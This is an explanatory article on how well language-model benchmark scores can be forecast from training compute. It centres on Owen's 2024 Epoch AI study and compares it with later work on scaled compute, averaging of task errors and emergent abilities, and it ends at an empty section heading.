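# Predicting language-model benchmark scores from training compute

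## What the study measured and what it found

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Models trained with more computation have tended to score higher. Because the largest training runs are very expensive, people who plan or regulate them want to know roughly what scores to expect beforehand. In January 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, which tests how well these scores can be predicted from the amount of training computation. Average scores across many tasks were fairly predictable, but scores on a single task were much less so. This account is based on the study's abstract and on later papers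 that describe its method.

### Benchmarks, compute and loss

Owen used two benchmarks, BIG-bench and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks from many contributors, on subjects including linguistics, arithmetic, social bias and software development. BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of 23 of its more difficult tasks. MMLU consists of exam-like questions on academic subjects. Each benchmark has a score for each task and an aggregate score, which is the average over all tasks. The score on a single task can fall even when the aggregate score rises. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the AI company DeepMind reported that its model Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, 7.6 percentage points above the company's earlier and much larger model Gopher, but did worse than Gopher on four subjects, including econometrics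 and formal logic.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. A good approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words in the training text. The factor of six covers about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Take Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. The calculation is 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP, which is also the figure in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, comes out at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little over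 a hundred times as much, or two orders of magnitude.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Loss falls predictably as parameters and data grow, and scaling laws are formulas that describe this fall. They are empirical, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that there is no mathematical guarantee they hold beyond the scales observed so far. Loss also doesn't directly measure what users and regulators want to know, such as whether a model can do algebra or find a bug. Benchmarks come closer, but when Owen began the study, it was unclear whether benchmark scores were as predictable as loss.

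### The question before Owen

The sceptical case came from a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* It used published scores from models of increasing size to test whether tasks that improved quickly from one size to the next kept improving quickly. For Gopher, it compared the gain from a small model to the 7-billion-parameter version with the gain from there to the full 280 billion parameters. The two gains showed no correlation on either BIG-bench or MMLU tasks. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters accounted for about 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion. The author had expected scores to rise quickly throughout on easy tasks and slowly on hard ones, which would have produced a clear positive correlation.

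Several commenters objected to the method. One argued that comparing two models gives only one observation, no matter how many tasks the comparison covers. Retraining the same model from a different random start would change its scores somewhat, as would testing the original model on new questions. A trend is hard to distinguish from that noise when the models differ in size by only one order of magnitude. Another commenter pointed out that many of the MMLU tasks have only around 100 questions.

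The author replied that noise alone would not give a correlation of zero. The middle model's score enters both gains with opposite signs, so a lucky result for that model inflates the first gain and shrinks the second. Pure noise therefore produces a negative correlation (−0.5 if all three scores are equally noisy). The author did find a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models, whose scores were close to guessing, but not among the larger ones. Another commenter argued that if noise makes the correlation negative and the data show zero, a real effect must be raising it. That seems the sounder reading, although the author thought it unlikely that two opposite effects would cancel so closely every time. On that reading, a task's last gain is a poor guide to its next one, but a curve through many models, spread over several orders of magnitude, might do better.

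In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) gathered 56,143 BIG-bench results for 51 models in six families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with much the same recipe. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict results they had hidden from it, using the model's family and number of parameters, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they hid results at random, the network explained more than 95% of the variation in scores. It explained 86% when they hid all of certain families' results on certain tasks.

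These high figures mostly measure how well the network fills gaps. Its training data included other models' results on the hidden tasks and the hidden models' results on other tasks. Forecasting the next, larger model is a different problem, which Ye and colleagues also tested in an appendix. When they withheld the largest GPT-3 model, the network explained 70% of the variation in that model's scores. For the largest PaLM model, it explained 15%, with a typical error of 27 points.

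### One curve for eleven architectures

Owen's study examined forecasts of this harder kind using a much simpler tool, a curve relating benchmark score to training compute. It covered eleven model architectures across five orders of magnitude of compute, so the most compute-intensive models used about 100,000 times as much as the least. This range answers the complaint that pairs of models were too close together in compute.

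According to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Owen pooled publicly available models from different families, even though some families may perform better than others with the same compute. In *Sloth* (2024), which presents a later method for predicting benchmark scores, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues call a law that ignores the family "less accurate but more generalizable". A forecaster who wants a separate curve for each family first needs scores from several smaller models in that family. A single curve for all families requires only an estimate of the model's compute, which may be all an outsider has for a model that nobody has trained yet.

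### Scaled compute

Raw compute is a flawed measure for comparing models because it doesn't reflect how developers divide it between model size and data. For any given amount of compute there is a best balance between the two, but developers often choose to train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Researchers call such a model overtrained. The formula 6ND counts all the extra tokens in full, although the later ones reduce the loss by less than the same compute would have done in a larger model. An overtrained model therefore sits too far to the right on a plot of scores against raw compute, and its score looks low for the compute used.

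Owen's remedy was scaled compute: the least compute that would reach the model's predicted loss if size and data were in the best balance. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, adopted the same measure and give the calculation in an appendix. It starts by putting the model's N and D into the formula for loss that came out of the Chinchilla work:

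L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited data. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β from training runs.

The next step is to find the cheapest combination of size and data with that same loss. If l stands for the part of the loss above the floor, so that l = L − E, the answer is

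N_opt = [A(α + β) / (lβ)]^(1/α)

D_opt = [B(α + β) / (lα)]^(1/β)

At this point a 1% increase in size lowers the loss by the same amount as a 1% increase in data, so shifting compute from one to the other gains nothing. The last step converts the pair back into FLOP:

C_opt = 6 × N_opt × D_opt

In an invented example, α and β are both 0.5, and a balanced model has a size penalty and a data penalty of 0.1 each, for a total of 0.2. Using the same compute to train a model a quarter of the size on four times the data doubles the size penalty to 0.2 and halves the data penalty to 0.05, so the total rises to 0.25. A balanced model with that total would have two penalties of 0.125. It would need only 64% as many parameters and 64% as many tokens as the original balanced model, and so about 41% as much compute. The overtrained model's scaled compute is therefore about 41% of its raw compute. The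 same correction applies when a model is too large for its data.

Scaled compute is only as accurate as the loss formula used to calculate it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests that formula on the original Chinchilla data. The formula described the whole dataset well, but when the researchers fitted it to part of the data and predicted the rest, the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula, as used here, also has no term for the quality of the training text or for better training methods. Two models with equal scaled compute can still differ for those reasons, and in Owen's pooled data that difference appears as scatter around the curve.

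### From compute to a score

A loss can go on falling towards its floor, but a score has to stay between 0% and 100%. A straight line through past scores will sooner or later leave that range. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that Owen got the most accurate results from a logistic curve, the most common kind of sigmoid. This is an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises steeply and levels off at a ceiling. One way to write it is

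score = σ(a(log10 C − m)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The number m is the order of magnitude of compute at which the score reaches 50%, and a sets how steeply the score rises. Because the formula uses the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase counts as a step of the same size. For a made-up benchmark with a = 1 and m = 24, the formula gives 27% at 10^23 FLOP, 50% at 10^24 and 73% at 10^25.

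The next steps outwards would be 12% at 10^22 and 88% at 10^26, making the four successive gains 15, 23, 23 and 15 points. So even on a perfectly regular curve, a large gain may come before or after a smaller one, depending on where the task is on the curve. A commenter on the LessWrong post suspected something like this, with each task following its own sigmoid. This is another reason the post's correlations could be near zero even if progress follows a regular pattern.

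Multiple-choice tests need one more adjustment, since a model that guesses at random still gets some answers right. MMLU questions have four options, so the usual floor is 25%. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses this value. With that floor, the made-up curve would run through 45%, 62.5% and 80% at the same three levels of compute. According to Maia Polo and colleagues, Owen's best versions either had a floor of zero or included an offset that has a similar effect.

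The flat start appears in real scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. In data from Epoch AI, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP score little or no better than random guessing, and some score worse because they don't handle the question format correctly. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rises by around 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster with results only from the flat part would have had very little basis for predicting where the rise would begin or how steep it would be.

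### The size of the errors

A curve can fit every known score closely and still forecast badly. A backtest checks for this by fitting the curve only to smaller models and comparing its predictions with the scores of larger ones. The figures in Owen's abstract are for predictions across one order of magnitude of compute. On the made-up benchmark, this would mean fitting the curve to models of up to 10^24 FLOP and comparing its prediction of 73% at 10^25 FLOP with the actual score of a model that size.

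The average absolute error was 6 percentage points for the aggregate score on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 points for individual BIG-bench tasks. Absolute error ignores whether a forecast was too high or too low, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. The error was smaller for the aggregate score partly because averaging smooths out much of what is peculiar to each task.

If the forecast is 73%, an error of 6 points means a true score of 67% or 79%. An error of 18 points means 55% or 91%, and models with those two scores are very different for most practical purposes. The made-up curve rises by 23 points between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which is close to its fastest rise. An error of 6 points still leaves a usable estimate of that gain, but an error of 18 points is nearly as large as the gain itself.

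Both figures are for a tenfold extrapolation in compute, and a longer one would probably be less accurate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* includes a comparable backtest on a single benchmark, with Pythia-12B as the target. Its forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of Pythia-12B's compute, and the error grew when the fit included only smaller models.

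Owen's forecasts did better than chance even for individual tasks, so Pimpale and colleagues slightly overstate Owen's result when they say that aggregate performance is predictable and individual task performance is not. Ye and colleagues found a 27-point error for the largest PaLM model. This is also an error on single tasks at a size the predictor had not seen in that family, but it is not directly comparable with the 18-point error because their measure gives extra weight to large misses.

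## Why an average is easier to predict than a single task

Forecasts for different tasks go wrong partly for different reasons, so some of their errors cancel in an average. If a forecast is 20 points too high on one task and 15 points too low on another, the forecast of their average is 2.5 points too high. How much error remains depends on the number of tasks and how strongly their errors are correlated.

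### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose that the forecasts for n tasks all have errors of the same typical size s, so that each error has variance s², and that any two errors have correlation r. The error in the average score is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum has n terms of s², one for each task, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of tasks. Dividing by n² gives

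variance of the average's error = s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

Let s be 18 points, Owen's error for single tasks, and let n be 23, the number of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. If the errors are independent, r is zero and the typical error of the average is 18/√23, or about 3.8 points. Owen's error for the average was 6 points, which the formula gives when r is about 0.07. Even a weak tendency for the errors to fall in the same direction would explain the difference between 3.8 and 6 points. This is only an illustration, because Owen's two figures come from different sets of tasks and are average absolute errors, which the formula treats as standard deviations.

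Averaging over more tasks does not remove the errors that tasks share. At r = 0.07, going from 23 tasks to 200 lowers the error only from 6.0 to 4.9 points. At r = 0.3, the error of an average over 23 tasks would be more than 10 points. One cause of shared error is a wrong estimate of a model's compute, which shifts the forecasts for all its tasks in the same direction. Another is unusually good training text, which can make a model better than the curve predicts on most tasks.

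Averaging also changes the shape of the curve. If each of ten tasks jumped from 0% to 100% at a single level of compute, and those levels were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, a task's earlier scores would not help predict when it would jump. The average would rise by 10 points at each jump, or about 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so a straight line through its past values would predict it well.

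### Averages and single tasks side by side

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, compared the two kinds of forecast on the same models. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three large collections of text called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Their forecasts had two steps. A scaling law predicted a model's loss, and a second formula turned the loss L into the average share of wrong answers:

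Err = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here ε is the share of wrong answers when the loss is very high, and k and γ set how that share falls as the loss improves. The researchers estimated these constants from small models and used them to predict the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Training that model took about 20 times as much compute as all the smaller runs used for the forecast.

The table gives the errors as a percentage of the true share of wrong answers. If a model gets 30% of answers wrong and the forecast was 33%, the error is 10%.

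| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The averages were much easier to predict, but the smallest errors were probably partly luck. If the 17 tasks had independent errors about as large as the four in the RedPajama row, their average would typically be off by around 4%. The forecast was also fragile, since the RedPajama error rose from 0.05% to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left a single model with 1.4 billion parameters out of the second step.

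They had chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because at least one of their small models scored 10 points or more above chance on each. The choice made little difference. The forecast for the average of all 46 tasks was within 3%, and the error stayed fairly stable even after they removed 40 of them. This fits the formula, in which most of the benefit comes from the first few tasks. With independent errors, averaging over six tasks removes about 60% of the single-task error, and averaging over 46 removes about 85%.

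### From a probability to a right answer

Some of the error on a single task is sampling noise. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. This is well below 18 points, so there must be other causes too.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason that benchmark scores are hard to predict, which is the way multiple-choice tests are scored. A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Scoring starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This is called the log-likelihood, and it is closely related to pretraining loss. The scoring program converts it to a probability, then ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add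 up to 100%. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, which is either right or wrong.

The last two steps depend on the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It gets the question right if the other 60% is spread evenly, with 20% on each wrong answer, but gets it wrong if all 60% is on one wrong answer. A forecaster who knew only the 40% could therefore not predict the score on that question.

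Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Only about 40% did when the score compared the correct answer with the wrong ones. Marking each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore them because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

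The paper adds that shifts among the wrong answers do not "average out" over a benchmark. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% on each of 100 questions, its average score could be 100% or 0%, depending on how the other 60% is divided among the wrong answers. The average score therefore can't be calculated from the average probability of the correct answer alone. The accurate forecasts of averages don't need this calculation because they extend a curve drawn through past average scores. This can work as long as the balance among the wrong answers changes gradually as models grow.

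### How many tasks follow a regular trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined each of the 46 tasks of Gadre and colleagues separately. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. Yet the average of the 46 tasks was predictable to within 3%. A smooth average is therefore no evidence that the individual tasks improve smoothly.

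The 39% figure does not apply directly to Owen's method, because Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss, not compute. They also counted a task as irregular if its scores followed a sigmoid, which they considered hard to extrapolate. Owen's method fits a sigmoid, so it might handle some of those tasks if the known scores extend beyond the flat part. The models were also small, so many of the 46 tasks may have looked irregular only because no model in the set did much better than guessing.

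The same task can also look regular in one study and irregular in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had used different prompts, model designs, and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models covered too narrow a range of loss to show the trend that appeared over the other group's wider range. Some of the unpredictability therefore comes from how researchers test a task and which models they choose.

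### Smaller errors with a single recipe

A group at Apple got much better results on single benchmarks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They predicted accuracy directly from compute with the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. Like Owen's curve, this one is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic scale. In an invented case with α = 0.2, a model that scores 37% would reach 53% with ten times the compute and 67% with a hundred times.

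The researchers estimated the constants from runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about 2 points. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, methods that predicted loss first and then converted it into accuracy had errors about three times as large, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

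Averaging helped here too, but less than it could have. A forecast of the average over ten of the benchmarks was off by 1.2 points. Ten independent errors of 2 points would average out to about 0.6, so some of the error was probably shared. One possible cause is that the formula assumes a perfect score is attainable, although some benchmarks contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions. When Krajewski and colleagues allowed for a lower ceiling, the error on HellaSwag fell from 3.0 to 0.8 points. But on WebQS, where the models were still far from a perfect score, the same change gave an implausibly low ceiling of 51%.

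An error of 2 points is much smaller than Owen's 18, and no experiment has separated the reasons for the difference. The shorter extrapolation explains some of it, but probably not much, because on a logarithmic scale a factor of 6.7 is more than four-fifths of the way to a factor of ten. However, some of the runs that Krajewski and colleagues predicted were only slightly larger than those used to make the forecast.

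The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. The Apple group used well-established tests on which its models clearly improved, and its fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. BIG-bench, by contrast, includes tasks on which models barely improve.

The training recipe probably matters too. All the Apple models in this test had the same design, the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, whereas Owen's models came from different developers. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic curves to one collection of models to predict accuracy from loss. When they applied the curves to models with other architectures and training data, the errors were around four times as large as on repeat runs of the original recipes. If the same factor applied to the Apple forecasts, their error would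 rise from 2 points to 8. The tasks and the distance would still account for a large part of the difference, but the comparison is loose because the curves used loss instead of compute.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Hu and colleagues mainly study a different kind of predictor, a neural network called NeuNeu. They trained it on the records of 144 training runs so that it could learn how a language model typically progresses, instead of assuming that scores follow a sigmoid or any other fixed curve. It predicts the scores for the last 80% of a new run from the accuracies in the first 20% and the probabilities that the unfinished model gives to individual words in a sample of text.

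Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true loss at each later point. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a network that used the earlier accuracies, and the rest came from the word-level probabilities. The network also predicted a range for each score that was meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and it did so 77.6% of the time.

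These errors look small beside Owen's partly because many of the scores hardly changed. The 57 subjects of MMLU make up most of the 66 tasks, and most of the test models were too small to do well on them. On MMLU, always guessing a task's average score from earlier runs gave an error of only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for NeuNeu. HellaSwag is a more demanding test of the method because its scores varied more. The same guess was off by 6.6 points there, and NeuNeu by 0.5.

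NeuNeu also differs from Owen's method in that it forecasts the rest of a run that has already started, so a developer must use a fifth of the compute before getting a prediction. The forecast can help the developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run. Predicting a larger model's abilities before its training begins still requires a method like Owen's.

### Equal averages, different abilities

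Two models can have the same average and be good at different things. Suppose a benchmark has eight tasks on general knowledge and two on programming. A model that scores 60% on every task has the same average as one that scores 75% on the general tasks and zero on the programming tasks. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a dataset of general web text, the models kept improving on general questions as compute grew but did no better than chance on code and mathematics. A forecast based on compute alone would miss this difference, because the choice of training text caused it.

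Subjects within one benchmark can also differ in how closely they follow its average. Krajewski and colleagues tested how well a model's score on each MMLU subject predicted its overall MMLU score. Sociology scores accounted for 99% of the variation in the overall score, formal logic and econometrics scores for about half, and professional law scores for none. A forecast of the overall score is therefore much less informative about formal logic, econometrics or professional law than about sociology.

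A large change on one task can have little effect on the average. If a model's score on one of 23 tasks rises from 10% to 80%, the average rises by only 3 points. That is half the typical error in Owen's forecasts of the average, so a forecast could look accurate even if it didn't account for the change.

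## Whether sudden jumps in ability defeat prediction

### What "emergent" means

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) proposed this definition and collected dozens of examples. On a BIG-bench test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, until the score jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at about 10^23 FLOP.

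Calling an ability "emergent" can imply that small models lack it, that it appears abruptly, and that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. Wei and colleagues include only the first claim in their definition, but they infer the third from it and describe the typical curve as abrupt. An ability that small models lack may improve slowly once it appears. An abrupt change may also be easy to predict, as when water boils suddenly but a thermometer shows that it is about to.

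Prediction did fail on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later beat chance without the design change they had proposed.

Even if an average is predictable, any of the three claims could still hold for a single task. Owen's 6-point error on BIG-Bench Hard would be possible even if scores on all 23 of its tasks jumped, as long as they jumped at different levels of compute. The 18-point error on single tasks doesn't show that their scores jump, since it has other possible causes. An average can also be emergent. Wei and colleagues include the MMLU average in their list because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while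 models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. An exact-match test gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then for an answer of n tokens

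probability of a fully correct answer = p^n

If all ten tokens of an answer must be right, a per-token accuracy of 80% gives a score of about 11%, 90% gives 35% and 95% gives 60%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5. At a per-token accuracy of 50%, the model gets only about one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test. Steady progress from 50% to 95% would therefore look like no ability followed by a rapid gain. Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect, because a question counts as wrong until the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other.

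Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps depend on how ability is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, progress looked much smoother. When they kept exact-match scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the BIG-bench abilities Wei had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. This figure is weaker evidence if those two rules are also common across BIG-bench as a whole.

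One reply is that exact success is often what matters. A program with one wrong token may not run. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also note that exact-match accuracy in the GPT-3 results still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size, though a logarithmic axis makes the rise look gradual. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute depends partly on what a score means for real mastery of a task.

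These objections apply more to the word "mirage" than to the argument. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that exact-match scores can jump, but they argue that a jump need not reflect a sudden change in the model. They also say explicitly that some abilities may still be emergent.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a forecaster can predict the per-token error, which changes smoothly, and convert it into a score. Suppose the error halves with each tenfold increase in compute, from 20% to 10% to 5%. The next value would be 2.5%, which gives a score of about 78% when all ten tokens of an answer must be correct. But the conversion assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. If all the errors fell in the same fifth of the answers, a per-token accuracy of 80% would give a score of 80% instead of 11%. Multiple-choice tests have no simple conversion,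 because the score also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options.

On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were flat. However, they could not use the loss to predict at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some abilities that remained absent in weaker models even under smoother scoring. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and repeatedly tested them on 12 datasets during training. Models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark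 C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option. The Brier score, on which lower is better, improved before the threshold, but never beyond the 0.75 that a model can get by giving all four options the same probability. These results support the claim that weaker models lack the ability. Performance improved gradually after the threshold, though, so the curve shows a bend more than a jump.

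Du and colleagues proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. Under this definition, a small model that has trained on enough text can have an ability that a larger model lacks. The definition also helps forecasters, since loss is fairly predictable from compute. But they learn a task's threshold only after some model has crossed it. The loss threshold of 2.2 also doesn't apply to models trained on other text, because losses on different collections of text are not directly comparable.

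The mixture of training text can also create a threshold. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, models learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain it.

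### Forecasts of four emergent tasks

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested whether emergent abilities are predictable. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. All 77 were base models, meaning they had not been trained to follow instructions.

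They then used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

Within each family, the first component rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much capability they gained from the same compute. The method therefore has two steps:

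S = θ log C + ν

score = hσ(β·S + α)

Here S is the set of three capability values for a model, θ and ν are constants for its family, and α and β are constants for the task. The ceiling is h, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Owen's curve.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the second formula to the 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, then predicted the other 30 models' scores on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. On the two arithmetic tasks, too many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores, which would have made prediction trivial. For those tasks, the researchers cut the limit to a quarter, about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and left GSM8K out of the capability measures.

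The capability curves predicted the stronger models well on all four tasks, even though the models used to fit them mostly performed poorly. Curves based on raw compute fitted the weaker models less well and predicted the stronger ones much worse. With so many models on the plot, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but continuous rises. Earlier studies often had only about five models spread over many orders of magnitude, too few to tell a steep rise from a sudden jump.

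In May 2024 the researchers published their fitted formulas as predictions for future models. By September they had collected 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions for the four tasks remained accurate. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary backtest, because they could not have adjusted the formulas to suit models that had not come out.

The poor result for compute does not fully apply to Owen's method, since Ruan and colleagues used raw compute and Owen used scaled compute. Ruan and colleagues' own method is also limited in practice, because it derives a model's capability values from benchmark scores, which don't exist until someone has trained the model. To forecast a future model, one must first extrapolate its capability from smaller models in the same family. Ruan and colleagues showed that one can use other abilities to predict when an emergent one will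 appear, which is easier than predicting it from a compute budget.

### Before the steep part of the curve

Even a smooth sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) credit Owen with observing that forecasts are especially hard before the steep part. For example, suppose two tasks both follow the logistic curve with a slope of a = 2, but task A reaches 50% at 10^25 FLOP and task B at 10^26.

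| Training compute | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 12% | 1.8% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50% | 12% |

At 10^23 FLOP, a model would typically get about two questions out of 100 right on task A and none on task B. Chance could easily produce or hide that difference, yet at 10^25 FLOP the scores are 38 points apart. The early difference is even harder to detect on multiple-choice questions. With a floor of 25% from guessing, the scores in the first row would become about 26% and 25%, and even a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points at that level. A real forecaster would not know the slope either.

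The same problem affects estimates of how difficult new benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because most of the available scores come from the flat part of the curve.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for useful information within the flat part. They object that earlier sigmoid forecasts, including Owen's and Ruan's, usually include models that have already passed the threshold. The objection seems weaker for Ruan's work, because Wu and Lo put the threshold on the Persian questions at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the limit that Ruan and colleagues used.

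Wu and Lo tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, using a smoother score based on the probability of the correct option. They sorted the questions by their difficulty for models below the threshold. As compute increased, performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse, and then improved steadily. On the hardest questions, it got worse before it improved. These trends roughly cancelled out at first, so the overall score stayed flat. On one hard MMLU question about where heat "doesn't flow", small models gave too much weight to an answer that would have been right without the "doesn't".

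Wu and Lo made their forecast by fitting separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaging the curves and converting the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, but an ordinary sigmoid did not. On arithmetic, the sigmoid did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

This is promising, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. Wu and Lo located the thresholds by looking at the full results, and they chose curve shapes to match the pattern they found. Someone looking only at the flat part would not know a threshold was near. The polynomial curves also have no ceiling, so they would eventually predict impossible scores.

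### Differences between training runs

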